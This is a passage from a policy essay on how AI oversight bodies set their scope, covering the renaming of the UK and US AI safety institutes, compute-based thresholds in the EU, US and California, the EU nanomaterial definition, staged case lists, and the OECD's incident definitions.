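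Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. Money and staffing may explain some of that gap, since the UK institute has more than three times as many people. But Congress has also not written the center's tasks into law, so an administration can change or ignore them on its own. When the government restricted access to Mythos and Fable in 2026, the center had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

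### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* dates from 21 November 2024, when institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco. They described themselves as technical organisations working to advance AI safety. In July 2025, members published a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

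After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members committed to the science of evaluation and the UK became the network's coordinator. The name change was a joint decision, unlike the changes ministers announced in London and Washington. But every member answers to a government, and the two largest had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names.

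The network has since worked on methods. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* introduces as part of the new focus. After meeting in Seoul, it then published a document on best practice, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

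With this narrower remit, institutes that disagree about whether discrimination or cyber-attacks matter more can still agree on how many times to repeat a test, or how to detect that a model has cheated on it. But a shared method does not commit any of them to testing for a particular harm.

### A new name with the old legal definition

The center's third name follows an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that it left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended in late November.

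Until a new definition takes effect, a law on artificial intelligence covers the same programs as before, whatever an agency calls them. A spam filter that fell under the law in August still falls under it in December. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, so the new name suggests something other than the programs the law covers. The article also found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

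The center now has a draft open for comment called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives a person with a task. Researchers measure it in today's models, but a reader could easily think the title refers to future ones. Krafft and colleagues had the same worry about definitions that compare machines with people.

So a change of name is weak evidence of a change of scope. Kyle renamed the UK institute and narrowed its scope on the same day, whereas Trump's order changed only a name. The restriction on the center's model assessments came between two renamings.

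### What an internal dispute costs and what an order costs

| Change | Who decided | Stated effect on scope or focus |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Technology Secretary | Bias and freedom of speech removed, work on crime expanded |
| US AI Safety Institute to CAISI, June 2025 | Commerce Secretary | Focus on demonstrable security risks and foreign systems |
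| International network, December 2025 | Its members | Focus on the science of evaluation |
| CAISI to CAISSI, autumn 2026 | Followed the president's order on terminology | No change to the legal definition of AI |

When members of an oversight body argue over its scope, the dispute mostly uses up their time, as it did in New York. A minister's order changing the scope takes hardly any meeting time, but staff may have to abandon work they have already done.

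Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 committee members meet for three hours a week and spend 40 weeks on a definition, for a total of 2,400 hours. Then suppose a minister orders an institute to drop a subject for which four employees have each spent a 1,700-hour year building tests. The order wastes up to 6,800 hours, nearly three times as many, without any meeting about scope. If the employees had not started on the tests, it would waste almost no work. The UK institute seems to have been nearer to this last case, given how little it had published on bias.

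The changes also affected partnerships and continuity differently in the two countries. Ian Hogarth chaired the UK institute before and after its renaming, and it added the Home Office as a partner while keeping its links with AI companies. The US center has had no permanent leader since Burns's successor resigned after a few months. A company deciding whether to share an unreleased model with the center cannot be sure who will run it next year or who will see the results. The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that technical cooperation can continue despite considerable instability, at least when both governments want to know about the same foreign model.

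### Two panels with limits from the start

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the Bletchley Park summit in England, which also marked the launch of the UK institute. Governments there asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the science on "frontier AI", roughly the most advanced models. The writers still had to do some work on the scope, and they settled on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks. This did not delay them for long. The interim version came out on 17 May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

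The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. It asked the panel's 40 experts to cover the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, but only in the non-military domain. The panel summarises research without recommending particular policies. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against, and asked for a summary report each year, the first for an intergovernmental meeting in Geneva that July.

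| Body | Founded or commissioned | First main product | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 2 November 2023 | Test results, 20 May 2024 | 200 days |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 2 November 2023 | Interim report, 17 May 2024 | 197 days |
| UN scientific panel | 26 August 2025 | Summary report, due in July 2026 | Just over 10 months |

Two hundred days after Mayor de Blasio announced New York's task force, its members were still debating what an automated decision system was. A fixed scope probably explains some of the difference between the task force and these bodies, but the latter had other advantages. Bengio had the final say over the report's text, and the institute had a director and full-time staff. Neither needed a police department's consent. The UN panel is the better comparison because it has many members from many countries, and choosing them took about half of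 its first ten months.

Each limit left out something important. A report on general-purpose AI excludes most of the systems that raised concern in New York, such as the model that helps choose which child welfare investigations to review. It could still discuss bias in chatbots, and the first full edition had a section on that. The February 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks at the frontier and dropped that section.

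The UN panel can study a hospital's diagnostic software or a city's benefit formula, but not an army's targeting system, which belongs to the separate weapons talks in Geneva. This boundary is clear for a missile but much less clear for a general-purpose model, which can find flaws in a hospital's network for the hospital's engineers or for a military unit that plans to attack it. The panel can presumably describe this ability, but it cannot study its military use, which is one of the uses governments most need to understand.

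### Whether somebody else covers the gap

Critics of the renamings think governments used scope to change whose problems count. Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote that "language is never neutral" in governing AI, and saw the American change as a turn from public accountability towards speed and competition. AI Now (2025), which produced the shadow report on New York, objected to the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. It thought the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' weaknesses could create new dangers.

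Defenders of a narrower scope say that a body with fewer subjects can cover them properly. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) argued that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks, and that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its AI assurance work and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the first renaming of the American institute as a continuation of its "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

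The British institute's output since 2025 supports the defenders' case on delivery, and the July test of Kimi K3 shows how quickly a team can work when nobody has to negotiate what to test. Their case is weaker on the subjects left out. The Fairness Innovation Challenge gives useful support to people who develop remedies for bias, but it does not replace testing a powerful model before millions of people use it. The institute has the staff and the agreements with companies to do such testing. If it does not look for discrimination, another office needs similar access before Kyle's division of labour can work.

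Another forum, the Geneva talks, exists for military uses, though it has not yet produced any binding rules. The UN panel would probably have had a harder time winning support if it had tried to replace those talks.

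## Provisional definitions and adjustable thresholds

Unlike a safety institute, a committee, treaty group or legislature seldom has one person above it who can settle its scope. But it can adopt wording it knows to be imperfect, start work and correct the wording later. This should also give people less reason to fight over the wording. In the earlier bargaining example, the broad definition cost the software company €80,000 a month more than the narrow one. That difference adds up to €9.6 million if the company expects the definition to last ten years, but only €960,000 if it expects a fresh decision after one year. A planned review therefore lowers the stakes only if the company believes it will happen.

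A provisional definition needs five parts to work:

- A text good enough to start with, which sorts most ordinary cases correctly even if it gets some odd ones wrong.
- A statement that the text does not bind later decisions, so that members need not treat every word as a precedent.
- A named person or body with the power to change the text.
- A date for the review, because otherwise nobody has to begin one.
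- A rule for cases decided under the old version. A company whose product fell outside the old wording needs to know whether a change affects that product or only new ones.

The Geneva group's characterization of autonomous weapons has the first two parts at most.

### A definition in a companion paper

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it to write ethics guidelines, then recommendations on policy and investment. The group had 52 members from companies, universities, trade unions and consumer organisations, and only six months to draft the guidelines. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, later described its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

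The High-Level Expert Group on AI put its definition in a separate paper, *A definition of AI* (2018), which expanded a sentence the Commission had already published. In the longer version, an AI system pursues a complex goal by perceiving its surroundings, interpreting data, reasoning about them and choosing an action. The paper's running example is a machine that photographs a floor, decides whether it is dirty and switches on a vacuum cleaner. This machine resembles the Roomba, the one technology that split the researchers Krafft and colleagues surveyed.

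The group stated on the title page that the definition applied only to its own documents. In a disclaimer, it called its description of the field "a very crude oversimplification" and said it did not intend to define all AI techniques precisely. A member who found a counterexample would therefore have shown only that the definition was imprecise, which the group had already admitted.

The paper came out on 18 December 2018, the same day as the first draft of the guidelines, so the definition did not delay the draft. More than 500 people commented. The group delivered the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, 284 days after its first meeting, and its recommendations in June.

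The group still had a boundary dispute over whether the guidelines should discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical machines that could learn any intellectual task a person can. According to Smuha, members were still debating this in the last hour of the last meeting, and on the most controversial points they often did not divide by the kind of organisation they came from. This suggests that a boundary question can be hard in itself, and it counts against the view that such disputes always disguise material interests.

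The group finished despite the dispute. Its rules called for consensus but allowed a vote if consensus failed, and any member could write a dissenting opinion. All members signed, with a note that not all of them agreed with every statement.

It is hard to say how much the companion paper contributed to this success. The guidelines were voluntary, so nobody's legal duties depended on the definition. New York's task force stalled even though it too was only advisory, but it had inherited its definition from a statute, and some of its members worked for the agencies whose software was under discussion. The expert group could write its own definition and did not need to see anybody's systems.

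The paper set no review date for its definition and named nobody to revise it, but this did little harm because others felt free to change the wording. Samoili and Lopez Cobo explain that researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre used the definition as the starting point for their own operational one. EU legislators later chose different wording for the AI Act.

### Counting a model's training computation

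The other three designs use a number. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while adjusting a model's parameters, the internal values that determine its behaviour. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Heim (2024) argues in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* for using training computation as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve closer scrutiny.

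A study for the Joint Research Centre, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, covers two ways of making the estimate. One uses the size of the model and of its training data. For most language models, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the data. The computer needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

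6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

The other method uses the hardware. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the training run should take

(1.8 × 10²⁵) / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 4.5 million seconds ≈ 52 days

If the data centre's records showed that the run lasted 150 days, an inspector would have a reason to ask questions.

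This model passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on about the 29th day of training. It finishes 80% above that threshold, but at less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold used in the American order and in California. The developer would probably then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If that took another 0.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁵, still between the two thresholds. A successor with three times the parameters and twice the data would need about 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations and would pass both.

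Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, which makes the first formula harder to apply. Erben and colleagues see a need for standard counting methods.

### The American interim threshold

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, set temporary thresholds for reporting. Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions under which developers must report to the government about their models, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined those conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

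Officials could take their time over the technical conditions because a rule already applied. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A second Trump order directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, according to the US Code notes on the legal website CounselStack.

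As far as outsiders could tell, no finished model passed the interim threshold of 10²⁶ while the order was in force. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported in February that no known model had crossed it, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two that had by April. The design was sound, but it rested on an executive order, which any later president can revoke.

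Trump's own administration returned to the question in 2026 with a different kind of boundary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to define a "covered frontier model". Whether a system qualifies depends on its cyber capabilities, which the government measures through a classified process. Companies join the resulting review voluntarily. Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly than counting the operations used to train it. However, a developer cannot run the test until the model exists, and outsiders cannot check a classified result.

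### A presumption in Europe and a yearly review in California

The EU AI Act has stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. A model qualifies under *Article 51* if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The threshold creates only a presumption, so a wrong classification can be corrected in either direction. The developer of the example model would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer could then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative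 or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. Prighter, a compliance company, reprints these provisions with the rest of the chapter.

These decisions now have consequences because, on 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

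The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without a new law. But Article 51 sets no deadline, and the Commission has been slow. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That November it proposed changes to the Act that left the threshold alone. The technology lobby group CCIA criticized this, telling Euronews that the number was outdated. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and the text of 27 July still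 set the threshold at 10²⁵.

California, by contrast, sets a date for reviewing its definitions but gives the reviewer little power to change them. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

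An earlier draft of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust a key definition by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the department's annual report, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can change the definition. There is a democratic argument for this, since the definition determines who faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it also means the department can report on time every year without the threshold changing.

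The department collected public comments until 1 June 2026. The first report is not due until the new year, and California's register of agency reports showed no filing in August (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

### The nanomaterial definition of 2011

The EU has already tried combining a review date with the power to revise in a field with similar problems, the regulation of nanomaterials. These materials consist of extremely small particles, and a substance can be stronger, more reactive or differently toxic in this form than in bulk. Regulators needed a definition to decide when special safety checks should apply, but EU laws on chemicals, food and cosmetics did not share one.

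The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) classified a material as a nanomaterial if at least 50% of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in at least one dimension. Counting by number matters because one particle a millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nanometres, so a threshold based on weight could miss a material whose particles are mostly small.

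The text had four of the five parts of a provisional definition. It was precise enough to use. The Commission wrote that the definition should not prejudge the scope of any law, so legislators could include or exclude materials. The Commission could revise the definition, and promised to review it, particularly the 50% threshold, by December 2014. Individual laws could also set a threshold between 1% and 50% where concerns about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified it. The Commission had no strong scientific reason for 50%. Its advisers had suggested a statistical approach with a threshold of 0.15%, but the Commission rejected it because too many ordinary materials would have qualified.

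Regulators did a lot of work under the provisional text, though not in every field, and the European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) describes it.

| Field | Use of the 2011 definition |
|---|---|
| Biocides (such as disinfectants) | Legislators put its core into the 2012 regulation |
| Medical devices | The Commission put it into a 2012 proposal, which became law in 2017 and applied from May 2021 |
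| Chemicals | The Commission added it to the main chemicals regulation in 2018, with effect from January 2020 |
| Food and cosmetics | Officials considered adopting it, then kept their older definitions and waited for the review |

The European Commission found that people had successfully applied the definition to a variety of materials in the fields that adopted it. Users also had trouble with unclear words and with measurement, since clumps of particles are hard to count. Better laboratory methods and guidance solved some of these problems without changing the definition's text.

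The review began on time but ended seven and a half years after the date the Commission had set. The Joint Research Centre published three reports in 2014 and 2015, and the last set out the options on which the eventual changes were based. The Commission consulted the public on its proposals only in 2021 and adopted the revised definition on 10 June 2022.

The review disrupted food and cosmetics regulation most. Regulators in both sectors had started to align their rules with the common definition but stopped when the review began, so a material could count as a nanomaterial under one EU law and not under another. Even the EU Ecolabel, a single scheme for greener products, used the common definition for hard-surface cleaners in 2017 and the older cosmetics definition for cosmetics in 2021. The Commission attributes most of the slow uptake to other causes, such as the timetable for revising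 each law. That may be right overall, but the Commission also reports that the two sectors decided to wait for the result of the review, so the promise of a revision did delay alignment there.

Despite the delay, the revised definition was not very different from the original. Most of the changes clarified words or wrote existing practice into the definition. The main extension replaced a list of special carbon materials with a general rule for very thin fibres and plates, which covered some additional materials. The evidence had improved in the meantime, but it is hard to see why clarifications already under discussion in 2015 needed seven more years.

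### When provisional texts harden

Critics say that provisional definitions become permanent, and the nanomaterial case supports their claim. In 2011 the Commission conceded that there was no scientific evidence for 100 nanometres as the upper limit, and it singled out the 50% threshold for review. It kept both numbers, and in 2022 it also removed the option of a lower threshold, over objections from environmental and other campaign groups. By then several laws, laboratory methods and guidance documents used the 50% figure, and keeping them consistent had become a reason in itself to retain it.

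Something similar may be happening to the 10²⁶ threshold. It began as a stopgap in a 2023 order that has since been revoked, and two years later California put it in a statute. Legislators had reasons to choose it, including the wish to align with rules elsewhere, but it is now much harder to change than it was in 2023.

A definition can last a long time and still be good. Regulators and companies benefit from using the same words for the same things, and the 2011 text was useful for a decade. Drafters can still make a definition easier to change. They can keep it short and put examples and measurement rules in guidance, which officials can update without the full formal procedure. Laws can also refer to the latest version of the definition instead of copying its text, as the Commission now recommends. Several laws had copied the 2011 text, so revising the original did not change them. Referring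 to the latest version would update them all at once, but legislators would lose some control over what their own laws cover.

The hardening of provisional definitions does more damage to the negotiations. Members who have watched a provisional text last for eleven years will bargain over the next one as if it were permanent, so the amount at stake in the software company's decision rises from €960,000 back to €9.6 million. The expert group avoided this problem because its definition imposed no duties. The drafters of a binding rule would need another way to make the review credible.

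### When thresholds go stale

Almost everyone who writes about the EU's threshold calls it outdated, but they can mean opposite things. France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare local companies the extra duties, and experts including Yoshua Bengio have also supported a revision. They argue that 10²⁵ FLOP marked the frontier when legislators chose it and no longer does. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts how quickly the number of models above the threshold could grow.

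| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Even if the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, the new threshold would probably cover more than twice as many models at the end of 2028 as the current one did in April 2025.

However, developers keep learning to do more with less computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimisation and new architectures among the reasons. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year (a hypothetical rate), an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years and 6.25 × 10²⁴ after four. The last figure is below the EU's threshold, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the ability is dangerous.

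So the Commission cannot update the threshold without deciding what it is for. The number should rise if the aim is to watch only the few most advanced models, but stay the same or fall if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. Californian legislators seem to have had the first aim, since the department must review the definition of "frontier model" so that it applies to models at the frontier. They also acknowledged, in findings reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks.

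A threshold could also adjust automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecasts that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep an office's workload manageable. But companies often keep the size of their training runs secret, so a developer might not know what the threshold was. The rule would also stop covering a model once somebody else trained a large enough one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before.

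Developers can also stay below a fixed compute threshold on purpose. If the maker of the example model cut its training data from 15 trillion tokens to 8 trillion, training would use 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and the model would escape the EU's presumption. The model would lose some capability, but its maker could recover part of it by other means. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* examines four: fine-tuning, reusing or expanding an existing model, and spending more computation when the model answers questions instead of during training. The paper demonstrates that the loopholes are possible, but not that companies use them to avoid the law. Most of these techniques save money or improve products, so companies would adopt them anyway.

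Careful counting rules close some of the gaps. California counts computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward a model's total, even when the developer began with an earlier model. But rules for counting training computation cannot cover computation used afterwards, so an authority also needs some power to examine models below the threshold, as the EU has. A study by the Joint Research Centre, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, suggests using the number of people who rely on a model as a further indicator. This might also partly answer *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, which argues that single-dimension thresholds move the Act away from technological neutrality. But the internal note that lists the threshold as a priority for 2026 also lists the criteria for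 systemic risk among the items to postpone. If the Commission neglects those criteria, more will depend on the threshold than its defenders intended.

### What companies can plan for

A threshold that officials can change is a problem for a company that has to order chips and schedule a training run months ahead. The example model took 52 days to train, and its developer would have made most of the important decisions before training began.

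In California's review, the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training computation does well on the first two points, which is much of its appeal over tests of capability. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to a run, before training begins. They also recommend regular review periods, which would help companies more than review "when necessary" because a company can plan around a known date.

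The Commission recommended against revising the definition of nanomaterials again for at least five years, so that legislators would have time to adopt it. Five years is reasonable for a definition based on particle size, but it would be too long for a threshold based on training computation, because the number of models above the EU's threshold may grow more than fivefold from 2025 to 2028.

Past cases suggest that an uncertain review is worse for companies than a scheduled one. The interim American threshold disappeared overnight for political reasons, and food and cosmetics producers spent eight years under definitions that regulators had once meant to replace. Transition rules would reduce the remaining uncertainty. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶, the maker of the example model would need to know whether its duties ended at once. If the Commission lowered it, developers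 of models already on the market would need time to run tests that the rules had not required when the models were trained.

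## Starting with known cases and widening the scope in stages

A provisional definition still has to sort every system, at least roughly, before anyone starts work. A body can also leave the general wording for later and begin with particular systems that everyone accepts it should examine. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect real cases. Members, agencies, journalists and the public name systems already in use and describe whom each one affects.
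2. Agree on the easy ones. Members accept the systems that nobody disputes and set the others aside without debating them.
3. Begin the substantive work on the accepted systems, such as inspecting them or writing requirements for them.
4. Add further classes by a set test. The body decides in advance who can propose a class, what the proposer has to show and who makes the decision.

The last step is easy to neglect. Without it, members who are content with the first few cases can block all the others, leaving the scope limited to what was meant as a temporary starting point.

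### Why cases are easier to agree on

One reason is that a specific case has known stakes. A software company facing a rule for "any system that assists a decision" must think about every product it sells or might sell. But only the maker of the program that matches students to schools has much to lose when the question is whether to inspect that program.

People can also agree about a case for different reasons. One member may want to inspect a police tool because it uses machine learning, and another because its mistakes could put somebody in jail. A definition would make them choose between those reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a shared decision without shared reasons an "incompletely theorized agreement" and argues that courts rely on such agreements constantly. They would also explain why the researchers surveyed by Krafft and colleagues agreed about most technologies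 without sharing a definition.

Finally, starting with a list of cases lets members postpone the ones they dispute. Suppose they look at 20 tools and disagree about six. A definition has to include or exclude each of the six, so disagreement over any one of them can delay the text. With a case list, members can go ahead with the other 14.

The method has weaknesses. Under a consensus rule, a company can keep its product off the list by disputing it, so the second step needs either a vote or a rule that members cannot object to inspections of their own systems. Agencies that nominate cases may offer their most harmless ones. People also cannot nominate systems they have never heard of. For example, a family refused housing may not complain about the formula that ranked them because they don't know it was used.

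### A city with 200 tools

Suppose a city uses 200 software tools, and 80 of them affect people enough to deserve an inspection. Its oversight body can inspect two a week. If the body defines its subject first, it spends 40 weeks on the wording before it inspects anything.

If an oversight body works in stages, it spends four weeks collecting cases. People name 30 tools, and the members immediately agree that 12 are in scope. The members discuss the test for each new stage while the staff inspect the tools from the previous one.

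| Stage | Tools inspected | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed cases | 12 | 5–10 |
| Tools that score or rank people for housing, benefits or policing | 48 | 11–34 |
| Other tools that departments identify through a questionnaire | 20 | 35–44 |

The two routes compare as follows.

| | Definition first | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| First inspection | Week 41 | Week 5 |
| Tools inspected by the end of week 40 | 0 | 72 |
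| All 80 inspected by the end of | Week 80 | Week 44 |

The staged timetable is based on members agreeing on each test quickly. If they took 20 weeks over each one, the body would finish in week 58, still 22 weeks ahead of a body that settled its definition first. But if they never agreed on the first test, the staged body would stop at 12 tools, and the other would overtake it in week 47. Staging is therefore better when a definition is unlikely to come soon, but worse when the members who accepted the easy cases don't intend to go further.

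Random inspections would help the body find tools that nobody has reported. If it also inspected ten of the 188 tools outside the first stage, chosen at random, it would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 20 tools that would otherwise have to wait for the questionnaire.

New York's task force moved in this direction with its priority levels, but only after most of its time had gone.

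### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

Once a system meets the EU AI Act's general definition of AI, Annex III determines whether its use is high-risk. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants does not have to work out whether its product is dangerous in general, because legislators have already listed that use.

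But the list can't bring back a hand-written benefits formula that fails the definition of AI.

A list of uses can also cover too much. Employment software, for example, includes programs that only file applications by job title. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Such a system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so the exemption could cover the filing program but not one that ranks applicants by profiling them.

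The provider makes this decision itself, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. Parliament and the member states kept it in the Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended the Act, but removed information from the public entry, including the provider's reasons and the countries where the system is on the market. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights and human rights groups, calls Article 6(3) a "huge victory for industry lobbyists" and says the shorter entries will make it harder to check how companies classify their systems. These groups opposed the entire Omnibus, but they are right on this point, because an outsider who can see that a company claimed an exemption, but not why, has little basis for challenging it.

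The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It could perhaps add software that scores prospective tenants, by treating rented housing as an essential service. It could not add companion chatbots for children, because none of the areas covers them, and only legislators can create a new area. The procedure therefore works much better for harms that resemble known ones than for new kinds of harm.

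Legislators can move quickly when a new harm attracts enough attention. Through the Omnibus, they added a ninth practice to the Act's separate list of bans. The new ban covers generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission says it takes effect in December 2026. EDRi objected that the change was rushed and that the Act already had a review procedure for amending the bans. Using that procedure would have allowed more scrutiny, but it probably would not have produced a ban this year.

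The high-risk list is still untested because its main duties start only in December 2027. EDRi points out that a system already on the market by then may escape those duties unless its maker substantially modifies it, although public authorities must bring their systems into line by August 2030. The Commission's delayed draft guidelines add examples for each area, which it says "may be updated over time", according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

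### Collecting incidents while defining them

The OECD wanted a public record of harms caused by AI, which required some idea of what counts as an "AI incident". It started collecting cases while its experts were still working out the definition.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The OECD discusses a global incident tracker with companies in Singapore |
| July and August 2022 | Workshops consider a rough first definition |
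| October 2023 | A paper compares existing terms and includes a preliminary working definition |
| Late 2023 | The public monitor opens |
| May 2024 | The OECD publishes its definition |
| December 2024 | Members approve a common reporting framework, published in 2025 |

The definition took 657 days from the first of those workshops, longer than New York's task force had for its whole mandate. The delay did less damage because the collection did not have to wait for the definition. The monitor gathers news articles, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so people could read about reported harms and look for recurring kinds. The drafters could also test their wording on the real events in those articles.

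The data could not show how common any harm was. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may lead to dozens of articles, while a program that underpays thousands of families leads to none until somebody notices. A rising count may only mean that journalists have become more interested. The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. In *AI Incidents*, a paper from a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2025) recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Mandatory reporting matters most for harms that only the company can see, but it brings back the need for a firm definition, since a company cannot fairly be punished for failing to report something that nobody has described.

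The final version defines an incident as involving actual harm and a "hazard" as involving only potential harm. According to the text reproduced by beSpacific, a blog for legal researchers, the harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) lets each jurisdiction choose which incidents to address. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which followed, sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident and likewise allows countries to adapt their responses to their own laws. The member countries could agree on a vocabulary fairly easily because it did not oblige any of them to act.

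### Canada's directive on automated decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* combines a staged scope with real duties. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets rules for federal departments, brought it into effect in April 2019. The directive defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers".

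That is about as broad as the New York definition that caused trouble. Canada avoided a similar stall partly because the Treasury Board could issue the directive without agreement from every department. The board also limited the directive to decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, to services for people outside the government, and to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

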